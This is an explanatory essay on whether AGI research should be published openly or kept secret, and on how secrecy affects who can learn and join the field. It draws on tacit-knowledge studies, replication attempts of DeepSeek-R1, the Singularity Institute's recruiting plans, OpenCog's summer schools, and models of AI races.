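# Open and Closed Publication of AGI Research, and Who Can Enter the Field

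## What can be kept secret in AI research, and how people learn to do it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Several companies and a few research institutes aim to build one or to find out how to do so safely. AI researchers customarily publish their findings, posting papers online as preprints before any journal has reviewed them and often releasing the code as well. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cited the community's backlash against a closed-access AI journal as a sign of how strong this custom was. But some researchers think that work toward AGI is too dangerous to publish, and some companies keep their work private for commercial reasons.

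People learn to do research from what is public, or from someone who already knows how and is willing to show them. Whether or not the reasons for publishing less are good, a side effect is that people depend more on finding someone to show them.

### What a laboratory can open or close

A modern AI model starts as an idea, usually a design for a neural network and an algorithm for training it. Engineers turn the idea into code, gather training data, and run the code over the data for weeks on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips (GPUs). This produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. The laboratory also tests what the model can do and works on methods to keep it from doing harm. It can therefore open or close at least seven things: ideas and algorithms, code, training data, weights, use of the model, knowledge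 of what it can do, and safety methods.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list that also included the laboratory's goals. He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", meaning that a laboratory can be more or less open in each of several ways. Even the most open laboratories of 2016 could have been more open, he observed, for example by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on meetings.

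Two invented laboratories, Larch and Heron, show how far apart the dials can sit.

| | Larch | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and algorithms | Outlines them in a short report | Keeps them |
| Code | Releases the code that runs the model, keeps the code that trained it | Keeps it |
| Training data | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Weights | Lets anyone download them | Keeps them |
| Use of the model | Open to anyone with the hardware | Open to paying customers, with some abilities for vetted users only |
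| Knowledge of what it can do | Gives a few test scores | Publishes long reports, dangerous abilities included |
| Safety methods | Publishes little | Publishes them in detail |

Which of the two is more open depends on what the reader needs. A start-up that wants a free model to build on will prefer Larch. An official who worries about what models can do will learn more from Heron. A student who wants to learn how to train such a model gets an outline from Larch and almost nothing from Heron, and neither provides the data or the training code.

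Larch has real counterparts, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. With *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that reasons step by step, DeepSeek released the model's weights and the code for running it, but did not disclose the training data (Smith, Patel and colleagues, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). Whether a company releases weights is a poor guide to what else it will disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about such things as data, computing power, testing and use. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that release weights, averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which did not release the weights of their flagship models, must have averaged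 about 40, because the middle band they share with DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

Open publication means releasing methods, results and, where possible, code to anyone, soon after the work is done. Open weights means that anyone may download the trained model and run it. Gated access limits the use of a model, or some of its abilities, to approved people or purposes. A laboratory can do any one of these without the others. People also use the word "open" differently. According to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), studies of the risks of openness typically cover every model with accessible weights and architecture, while people who write definitions also ask for things like training code and descriptions of the data. Permission to modify a model doesn't guarantee the ability to do so. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the case of weights whose licence lets anyone modify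 them, although most individuals lack the necessary computing power.

Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish between what researchers release, when they release it, and to whom. Their example of a contested choice is OpenAI's announcement in February 2019 that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use.

That fear is about an information hazard, which is true information that could cause harm if it spread. A release is more hazardous the more work it saves someone who would misuse it. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild the code from them. She thought releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. She suggested publishing the code that sets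 the system's goals, so that the public can check it, and withholding the code that pursues them. If it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper, though, students will struggle to do so as much as malicious readers will.

### The routes into the field

AI research requires no licence, and people enter it in several ways. The cheapest is self-study, in which a newcomer reads preprints, downloads code, reruns an experiment, then changes one thing and sees what happens. This depends on public papers, working code, data, and models small enough to practise on. Newcomers don't need contact with insiders, but they rely on what insiders have written down. DeepSeek's reasoning model prompted a burst of such material. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists a low-cost replication from Berkeley, another from Hong Kong for small models,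 a Chinese-language tutorial from a volunteer community, and Open-R1, a project to rebuild the whole training process in public.

A doctoral student spends several years learning from a supervisor, but still needs a public literature to build on and normally needs to publish as well. The supervisor is a professor, who may never have worked at a company that trains the largest models. In that case, the student learns the published methods very well but hears about the private ones through rumour.

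Newcomers on internships and residencies (longer stays, often for people from other fields) need only enough public material to get through the interview. The host supplies the rest, including the code base, the chips and colleagues to ask. In doing so, hosts give up some secrecy. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread between laboratories.

In a fellowship, an organisation pays a newcomer to spend some months on a project, usually under an experienced researcher. The mentor needs time for the newcomer and a subject they are free to discuss. A mentor from a closed laboratory can teach judgement and good habits but has to avoid discussing whatever the employer keeps private.

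The last route is to get hired for a neighbouring skill, such as software engineering or physics, and learn on the job. Very little has to be public for this to work. It may also be the best way to learn large-scale training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a free manual from a company that hosts and trains open models, calls such training "a learning-by-doing discipline", in which teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one every year. According to the manual, the main training of a model like Meta's Llama 3 takes two or three people. If that is right, few others can learn by working alongside them.

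Publication also affects who can enter the field because it serves as a credential. Bostrom argued that researchers like to work where they can publish, partly because papers show peers and future employers what they can do. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain. A newcomer without connections can point to a paper or code that strangers can check. Where nobody publishes, employers have to rely on tests and recommendations, and recommendations favour people who already know someone inside.

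### Why a paper is seldom enough

Some know-how, usually called tacit knowledge, passes between people who work side by side and hardly ever through documents. The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career studying how scientists acquire it. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes how laboratories copied a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in early 1968 and which stayed classified for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet people who worked only from the journal articles failed, as Collins later told Physics Today. One problem was the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode. A circuit diagram doesn't show that the lead's length matters, so people stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the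 laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built one too. Advice from a go-between who had never built the laser didn't help either.

In a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) sorted what people learn on such visits into five kinds of knowledge. The first is concealed, because a researcher keeps back the tricks of the trade or the journal has no room for them. The other four fail to get across even when everybody is trying to help. The two sides may attend to different variables, so that one doesn't think to mention what the other doesn't know to ask. Some things have to be shown because a description isn't enough. Some habits matter although nobody has noticed that they do, and some skills, like speaking one's own language correctly, are ones nobody can explain. Collins studied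 measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported a result that no Western group could match. A Glasgow team matched it in June 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and having a Moscow colleague in their own laboratory for two more weeks. Their leader thought they had mostly learned patience.

A laboratory that wants to open up can publish the tricks it has concealed, but not the habits it has never noticed. One that wants to stay closed may reveal something useful just by announcing success. A physicist told Collins that building a helium-neon laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work, but "Once you know it will go you can do it." Even a report that only says what a model can do may help a competitor in the same way, so it can also be an information hazard.

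AI research has cases like that of the capacitor lead. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, applied DeepSeek's published training method to an open model that DeepSeek had also used. The team's first attempt scored 30 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with DeepSeek's 47.

One of the faults they found is easy to follow. In DeepSeek's method the model answers each question several times (sixteen, in this experiment), and each answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ for being right or wrong. The training code then compares the answer with the others in its group:

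*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. But if all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the mean, so every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens with more questions as the model improves. The team therefore kept drawing questions until every one in the batch had both right and wrong answers. This was the last of several fixes and raised the score from 42 to 50.

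The remedy looks obvious in hindsight. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, also found that many necessary details were undisclosed. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether DeepSeek hid them, thought them too trivial to mention, or got its 47 points some other way. The delay was only about two months, but the team had a large company's chips and staff, and a student working alone could have been stuck for much longer. The team then released its code and data, so students no longer have to find the remedy themselves.

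Another problem is that some faults appear only in full-size training runs. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, the model in its manual, on 384 GPUs for nearly a month. It has 3 billion weights, which is small by the leading companies' standards. The short trial runs had gone well, but when the full run began, the training data overflowed the fast storage, and an index that grew with the planned number of training steps slowed everything down. The team fixed both faults, then ran into a worse one. Their code split the model across pairs of GPUs and mistakenly gave both halves the same random starting numbers. The training loss, the error measure that engineers watch during a run, still fell as expected. The team caught the bug because it had trained an earlier model and kept test scores from partway through that training. The new model, nearly twice as large, was doing worse at the same stage.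 They found the cause within a day and restarted the run, which had by then processed about a trillion words and word fragments. Someone without access to a cluster of that size would never have encountered the first two faults.

Tacit knowledge can become explicit, though. Hugging Face's manual is an attempt to write it down, and *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture by the company's researcher Lewis Tunstall, covers the same ground for students because, in his view, most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. AI systems can now recover some of this knowledge too. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that writes the missing code for a paper. It studies the code of related papers, learns from errors when it runs its own attempts, and looks for practices that groups of similar papers share. On 40 recent papers,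 the agent's code came, on average, within about 10% of the original code's performance. That is impressive, but the agent depends on code released with related papers and would have far less to go on in a field where nobody released any.

### Reading, using and joining

Arguments about secrecy in AI often treat three questions as one: who may read the research, who may use the models, and who may join the teams. The answers can differ. In February 2019, anyone could read OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, but hardly anyone could use the full model. Heron's customers can use the model as much as they like, but they learn nothing from it about how the company made it.

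Who can join a laboratory is a separate question from who can read or use its research. A laboratory can train complete beginners under a confidentiality agreement without publishing anything, or refuse to consider anyone without a doctorate even if it publishes everything. Smith and colleagues point out that limited access to computing power restricts who can take part even when the code and models are open. The dispute over AGI training schools is about whether keeping research unpublished must also mean keeping newcomers off the teams.

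## The claim that secret development rules out open training schools

There is a simple argument that it must. Suppose someone wants to run an open training school for AGI research, meaning a course that teaches the field's working methods to people nobody has vetted for trust. Then:

1. The school has to teach the methods that practitioners use, or its graduates won't be able to do the work.
2. A closed project withholds those methods.
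3. A school open to everyone would release them, because it can't control whom its students talk to.
4. So a closed project can train only people it already trusts.

The four steps are a reconstruction. The most obvious source for the argument is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2000 to build safe AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its early plans and its recruiting posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality where many of its researchers wrote, contain several parts of the argument but don't set it out in full. Secrecy entered these plans and posts surprisingly late. Someone may have made the full argument on the mailing lists of the time.

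The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first wanted to work in the open. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building the core of a self-improving AI as open-source software, so that outside programmers would contribute labour and ideas. By April 2001 he had added a note replacing this with a private research team, largely because he now thought the job might need fewer resources. That July, someone asked why the institute didn't let ten or twenty part-time volunteers write code under its guidance. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, replied that open source works best when people already understand what they are building and have running code that does something interesting, and that an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team, especially early on. These are reasons to doubt that beginners would be much use, and are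 unrelated to danger.

By 2009, some people on LessWrong thought that learning exercises could be dangerous. The post *Let's reimplement Eurisko* proposed rebuilding a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and circuit design. Lenat had never released the code, and rebuilding it from his papers is the sort of thing a newcomer does to learn. One commenter replied that this approach would lead to AGI but not to safe AGI, and was glad that the code was unpublished. In 2000, Yudkowsky had said that a thousand programmers would be playing with Eurisko if they could get the code, and he had meant it as a sign of the program's promise.

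### The institute's recruiting plans in 2012

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (June 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, described the people the institute would need if it ever hosted a team to build a "Friendly AI", its term for an AI that is safe and good for humanity. He wasn't sure the institute should host such a team, but thought the preparations would be useful anyway.

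Members would need the mathematical ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. They would also have to be altruistic, determined and unusually rational. His last two conditions, trustworthiness and a deep commitment to reducing AI risk, came from the need for secrecy. He wrote that most of the team's work would be on the design of AI systems, and that this work could become more dangerous if released to people who cared less about safety. A less committed member might accept an offer from Google or a hedge fund and take the dangerous knowledge with them.

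Muehlhauser thought the number of people on Earth who met all these conditions might be very close to zero, so the institute would have to create some. It would find people with enough mathematical ability, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. It would then select the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of these, try them out for three months, and keep the best few. In this plan the teaching starts well before anyone has earned the institute's trust, but at that stage it covers why the work matters and how to think clearly, not how to do the work.

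A companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), described the plan for finding such people. The institute was about to run SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for high-school students exceptional at mathematics, for about $30,000. It had no classes on risks to humanity's survival, and the organisers filled it by writing directly to students they wanted. They also planned to send leading mathematics and computer science departments the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which Muehlhauser considered one of their best recruiting tools. With more money, the institute could sponsor olympiads and arrange conversations so that promising students always had someone new to talk to next.

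A twenty-year-old second-year university mathematics student replied that they would like to be a researcher. They asked how to find out whether they were good enough and, if they were, how to prove it to the institute. They received an email address and a link to some suggestions. The institute had no public test for such a person to take, so it probably had little else to offer.

Many comments on the team plan were about the fixation on olympiads, but several were about secrecy. One commenter asked what funding a "secret" AI project would do to the institute's credibility, and worried that it could end donations. They imagined a donor backing away after the institute explained that it was training high-school students because it couldn't find researchers it trusted, and that the results were too dangerous to show. Another thought people would take the institute more seriously if it showed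 it knew something about designing AGI, which would mean publishing part of its research. A third suspected that other AGI projects would stop listening to safety advice from a competitor.

Commenters also worried about recruitment. One guessed that the strictest hiring requirement might be that staff never change jobs, and suggested studying people who had left jobs with government security clearances to see whether they misused what they knew. Another thought the institute should be pleased if a researcher went to Google, because it would then have a friend there who could warn it of trouble.

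These were guesses on a web forum, but donors do face this problem. A donor who can't see the work has to judge the people doing it, and in 2012 the institute had few conventional credentials to show. Better evidence comes from after 2018, when the institute adopted a policy of keeping its results internal by default.

### OpenCog's open training ground

A few years earlier, the same institute had sponsored something close to an open school. OpenCog was an open-source project to build human-level AI out of many cooperating components. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was also the institute's director of research, was one of its leaders. In 2008, Google funded 11 students to work with mentors on OpenCog and a sister project for biological data through Google Summer of Code, a program that pays students to work on open-source software. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog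 and GSoC* (2008), the most successful projects were small enough for one summer but still mattered to the larger project. One student, Cesar Maracondes, made a lot of progress on moving OpenCog's probabilistic reasoning system from a proprietary code base to the public one.

The next year, Linas Vepstas advertised the project on a public mailing list for linguists. In *Google Summer of Code 2009* (2009), he asked professors to pass the news on to students who might like some practical experience. Google Summer of Code's entry, *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), lists work on generating English sentences, controlling virtual dogs by language, and building a Python interface to make the software easier to use.

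Goertzel (2009) told OpenCog's mailing list that about 50 people had applied for nine places. He thought 20 to 25 of the proposals deserved funding, and said the choice had depended partly on which mentors were available. A closed project would have had the same shortage of money and mentors. But OpenCog's unsuccessful applicants could still read the code and work on it, and Goertzel offered them advice if they did. He told them that the best way to win a place in 2010 was to contribute code in the meantime. Three of the nine people chosen in 2009 had already made significant contributions.

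Xiamen University's *First International Summer School in Artificial General Intelligence* (2009) also offered open training, with two weeks of lectures followed by a four-day OpenCog laboratory. The lecturers explained OpenCog's design in detail, alongside competing designs by Pei Wang and Joscha Bach. The organisers chose foreign students by their CVs and a statement of purpose, which show ability and interest but reveal little about trustworthiness. Money was more of an obstacle, because the laboratory alone cost foreign students $1,000 with room and board, and there were no scholarships. Goertzel spent four weeks in China that summer organising the school and doing research, and wrote about the trip in *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009).

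Later schools were held in Reykjavik (IIIM's *AGI & Constructivist AI Summer School*, 2012) and Beijing. The Beijing school was free and attracted fifty students from many countries, who learned to use OpenCog, according to IIIM's *AGI Summer School Headed to Beijing in 2013* (2013). By then OpenCog no longer depended on the Singularity Institute to take on students, and Google Summer of Code's *OpenCog Foundation* (2012) lists it under its own name.

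OpenCog shows that people can run an open school for AGI research while others work in secret. But OpenCog had no secrets to protect, so it doesn't show that a closed project could run one. It also didn't produce AGI. Today's strongest AI systems are large neural networks that came out of other lines of research, so OpenCog's students were learning methods that turned out not to be very dangerous and that the leading laboratories didn't need. Even an excellent open school can teach the wrong methods, and its teachers may not realize it if the best methods are secret.

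### How the risk of a leak grows with the number of trainees

A closed project might admit strangers and make them promise to keep quiet. The trouble is that one broken promise can be enough. Suppose that each trainee leaks with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. (The 1% is invented, as nobody has measured it.) Each trainee keeps the secret with probability 0.99, so the chance that all *n* of them keep it is

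0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99ⁿ

This probability is about 90% for 10 trainees, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. It drops below 50% at the 69th trainee. The table compares these figures with those under two other assumptions.

| Trainees | Chance of no leak: 1% each, independent | Chance of no leak: 0.1% each, independent | Chance of no leak: 1% on average, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 93% |
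| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 90% |

If vetting makes people ten times less likely to leak, the project can train about ten times as many of them for the same overall risk. But one of Muehlhauser's commenters argued that if the institute's safety depended on perfect secrecy from even half a dozen researchers, then by its own standards it shouldn't be trying to build an AI. If each of six researchers has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 6%, which would be acceptable for a trade secret but is alarming for a technology that might kill everyone.

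The assumption of independence is doubtful, because trainees have the same employer and often the same grievances. For the last column, suppose there is a 90% chance that the project treats people well and nobody leaks, and a 10% chance that it goes badly wrong and each trainee then has a 10% chance of leaking. The average trainee still has a 1% chance of leaking, but the chance of no leak stays at about 90% however many people the project trains, because almost all the risk lies in whether things go wrong. If they do, about thirty of 300 trainees will leak. Assuming independence may therefore overstate the chance of a leak from a large school, and it understates how many trainees would leak in the worst case. The project should worry less about how many people it trains than about giving them reasons to resent it.

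The calculation also leaves out time. If the 1% is a yearly risk, ten people who stay for ten years are as risky as 100 people who stay for one. It also treats all leaks alike, although a trainee who repeats a formula at a party does less harm than one who joins a competitor. If Collins's findings about laser builders apply here, a well-trained person who leaves is more useful to a rival than a stolen document.

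The biggest omission is that applicants aren't a random sample. Anyone who badly wants the secret can apply to a school that takes everybody, and such a person will almost certainly leak it. A fully open school that doesn't require students to promise silence is a form of publication, so the claim that it would release whatever it teaches is correct.

### Ways round the argument

A school can avoid the problem by teaching only public prerequisites, such as mathematics, programming and published methods. A commenter on *Reaching young math/compsci talent* suggested that Yudkowsky spend an hour listing the books an ideal collaborator would have read, and set up an online group for people working through them. The commenter thought this could do as much good as SPARC with very little effort. Such a list would also have helped the twenty-year-old who didn't know what to study.

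Public courses increase the number of people who are ready to start, but those people still need a project to take them in and teach them the rest. How much is left to teach depends on the field. Mathematics goes out of date slowly, and Muehlhauser expected much of the institute's work to consist of inventing new mathematics, so public courses could have taught a student much of what they needed. Such courses would be less useful to someone who wants to train large models at a company where the important techniques are a few months old.

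Public problems can then show which of these people are any good. Muehlhauser had planned a list of open problems in Friendly AI that would attract even people who didn't worry about the risk. The following year, Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that writing up such problems was his next task and that the first draft might go on Facebook. One commenter on the team plan had suggested choosing safe problems that were typical of the whole and inviting those who did best to work on the dangerous ones. As the discussion brought out, it is hard to know which problems are typical before anyone has explored the dangerous ones. Publishing a list of problems also reveals to competitors what a project considers important.

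This is probably the best way in for a stranger, because a solution counts no matter who sends it. It also helps people who underrate themselves. A 2009 notice, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, reported that more than one brilliant person had not contacted the institute because they feared they weren't good enough. But tests of this kind are also biased. A commenter who knew two olympiad medallists said that both had been tutored early and had a parent who was a mathematics professor. Unpaid problems also favour people who can afford to spend months on them.

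A project can also admit people in stages and tell them more as it comes to trust them. The institute had some practice at this with its visiting fellows. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) called the institute "a very open community" and urged readers to apply if in doubt. According to notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), fellows had worked on a review of the AGI literature, conference demonstrations and decision theory. This work did not require the institute to share anything it considered dangerous.

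Training people in stages makes a leak less likely. If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, telling all 300 students leaves a 5% chance that it stays secret. If all 300 learn the public material and only five go on to learn the secret, the chance is 95%. But somebody has to pick the five, and the easiest evidence of good character to get is long acquaintance. This gives the founders' friends an advantage, followed by people who can afford to spend months living near the office. Long acquaintance may not even be good evidence. One commenter warned that people can be trustworthy in some situations and not in others.

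If the institute promoted only those who became deeply committed, it also risked losing the people most likely to notice that it was wrong, and a secret project has no outside readers to make up for their loss. Another commenter argued that a highly rational person would think AI risk was probably the best thing to work on, but would be quite uncertain and ready to change their mind. The commenter also asked who would catch the mistakes of the one philosopher on a team of mathematicians.

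Finally, an employer can hire people for ordinary reasons and teach them the secret methods afterwards, relying on contracts and pay as well as trust. Los Alamos did something like this when it gave lectures to scientists arriving to work on the atomic bomb. The conclusion that a closed project can train only people it *already* trusts is therefore false. Those it hires may get the best training, since they learn beside people who know the methods. But the project trains nobody else, and its payroll limits the number of places. The Singularity Institute had a budget of under a million dollars a year and feared losing staff to Google, so it would have had very few places.

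The claim that secret development rules out open training schools is too strong. Other projects can teach whatever they like, and a closed project can teach the prerequisites to anyone. But it can't teach its unpublished methods to everyone and still keep them secret, so the last part of the training has to happen inside the project, among people whom insiders have chosen. This restriction matters little while the public methods are nearly as good as the private ones, and more as the gap grows. How much it matters also depends on how the insiders choose. Public tests let them find strangers, while personal trust mostly leads them to people they already know. Muehlhauser estimated that insisting on all his conditions at once might have left the institute with nobody to choose from.

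## The general case for and against publishing AGI research

A closed project makes newcomers depend on insiders for the last part of their training. This dependence may be justified if publication makes AGI more dangerous, but it serves no purpose if publication makes AGI safer.

Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design advanced AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls such systems to use them for the common good. He thought openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, making the race between developers closer, and letting more outsiders take part.

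### Faster progress

Publishing spares researchers from rediscovering what others already know, so it should speed up research. Bostrom thought this was probably true when one laboratory chose to publish more than its business required. He was less sure about a law or custom that made every laboratory publish, because companies invest in research partly in the hope of profiting from secrets. Companies would still have some reason to invest, because copying an idea takes time, which gives its originator a head start, and because they can give software away and sell support for it.

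Whether faster progress is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so if superintelligent AI could greatly extend lives, people alive today would gain a lot from having it early. It might also prevent a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war. But faster progress would leave less time to learn how to control it. Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish most of their work in any case, so further openness would mainly help capabilities research, the work of making systems more able.

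He considered speed less important than the other two pathways because he didn't expect slightly more openness to change AGI's arrival date by much. But in 2016 the leading developers were already fairly open, and the difference between publishing and not publishing may have grown since. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that American laboratories' secret algorithms could become as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

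### Closer races

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them stay near the front. Bostrom imagined a developer with a working AI who needs another six months to design and test its controls. A developer with a two-year lead can take that time, but one with a one-month lead would be letting a less careful rival launch first. A control that makes the AI run more slowly can also let a rival get ahead. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

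This assumes that the leader would use the lead for safety, when it could also use it to get further ahead. There is also a theoretical case that complete openness would remove much of the reason to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled *N* laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on capabilities research. Going faster gives a laboratory a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated risk by at least

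*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the fraction of its value a payoff loses if it comes a month later, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The first term contains *N* because each laboratory counts only a third of the risk it creates.

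If every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, none can get ahead, so the second term disappears. Any research also moves all the laboratories forward together, so each one weighs all of the added risk against the gain, and the first term shrinks to *r*. The threshold drops to 0.25%, the same as if one rule bound all three. In Gan's example, the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that beats human scientists in every field grows from 18 months to 69, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

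The direction of this result is more interesting than the numbers, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that the model would reproduce the assumed pace. He also notes that real publication falls short of the ideal because releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what the others publish. A custom of publishing most things after a few months could therefore bring laboratories closer together while leaving the reward for getting ahead in place, which is the situation Bostrom worried about. The custom would also be hard to enforce, since, as Krakovna noted, outsiders can't easily verify how much of its technical work a company shares.

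A laboratory can also reveal what its systems can do without revealing how they work, but theorists disagree about whether this makes a race safer. In an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers who know more about each other's capabilities take more risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for companies that have agreed to go slowly. A long delay before their internal progress becomes visible lets a cheat build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The results may differ because the early model is a static game, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, so its developers can't watch each other and react over time as companies can.

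Experimental evidence on how people behave in races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. This pattern came from exploratory analyses, and the participants weren't running companies. If it holds for laboratories, publication would make unsafe development less likely by keeping anyone from falling far behind, but more likely by keeping anyone from getting comfortably ahead.

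Racing may itself cause secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, and that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. So when a laboratory in a close race keeps its research secret, this does not prove that secrecy made the race close or that it prevented a closer one.

### More people looking for errors

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly to humans as it changed. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he argued that the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. He wanted any such proof published too, because proposed proofs often contain errors that readers find. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt cited Linus's law, a programmers' saying that "given enough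 eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They thought a closed project would struggle to get the same level of criticism.

Computer security researchers have long believed something similar. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, supported this belief with a model in which hackers decide which systems to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit them and usually gain more. Examining an open system takes no effort, but examining a closed one does. Hackers with a lot to gain are the most willing to make that effort, and they are disproportionately bad hackers. When there are enough hackers, flaws in a closed system are therefore more likely than flaws in an open one to be found first by a bad hacker. The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine the open system without effort.

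A company that learns of a software flaw can often fix it, and programmers can read the code. AI research may lack both advantages. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that publication favours defenders in AI because it often does in software. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. A software patch cannot fix people's susceptibility to convincing fakes. Modern neural networks are also hard to inspect because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Outsiders find most faults by testing the model, so access to it may be more useful to them than its training code.

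The order of release matters too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory whose AI helps both attackers and defenders. If both get it at once, the defenders may have to do more just to stay as safe as they were. If the defenders get it first, they are protected for a while, but the laboratory has to weigh that against what it loses by delaying the general release. Giving defenders early access is a sensible compromise, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and an unknown student probably won't qualify.

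Bostrom saw another difficulty with the argument from many eyes, which is that outsiders who can make a published system safer can also make it more powerful, and the two effects might cancel out. He gave two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback, so safety work has a greater need for outside perspectives. Safety also benefits everybody, so outsiders with no stake in a company's success may be more inclined to work on it. The second reason counts against openness if a team is exceptionally altruistic, because outsiders would dilute its efforts. Bostrom added that most teams will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

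Wider engagement includes governments and the public, who can prepare better if they know what AI systems can do and what developers expect next. They don't need to know the algorithms for this. Openness about capabilities and plans would also make it easier for a government to see when to take over a project, whereas publishing the code would leave it with less to take over. Bostrom thought open collaboration might also affect an AI's design, perhaps by encouraging developers to build it in separate parts, but he couldn't tell whether that would make the AI easier to control.

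The last possible benefit is trust, because developers who expect to share in AGI's benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to rush. But a project could publish now, while the information would spread anyway, and stop when AGI is near, so its current openness wouldn't reassure rivals about the end of the race. Bostrom was more willing to recommend openness about safety techniques, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Newcomers to alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as intended, would then have a public literature to learn from even if capabilities research were closed.

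### Who decides, and who might misuse the results

Hibbard also made a political argument for openness. The designers of a superhuman AI would make decisions for everyone, as elected officials do, and would be strongly tempted to serve themselves. Transparency is the usual protection against such corruption. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites who think they know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They added that secrecy doesn't keep a closed group safe, since outsiders may use force against it, someone may subvert its leaders, or a member may defect.

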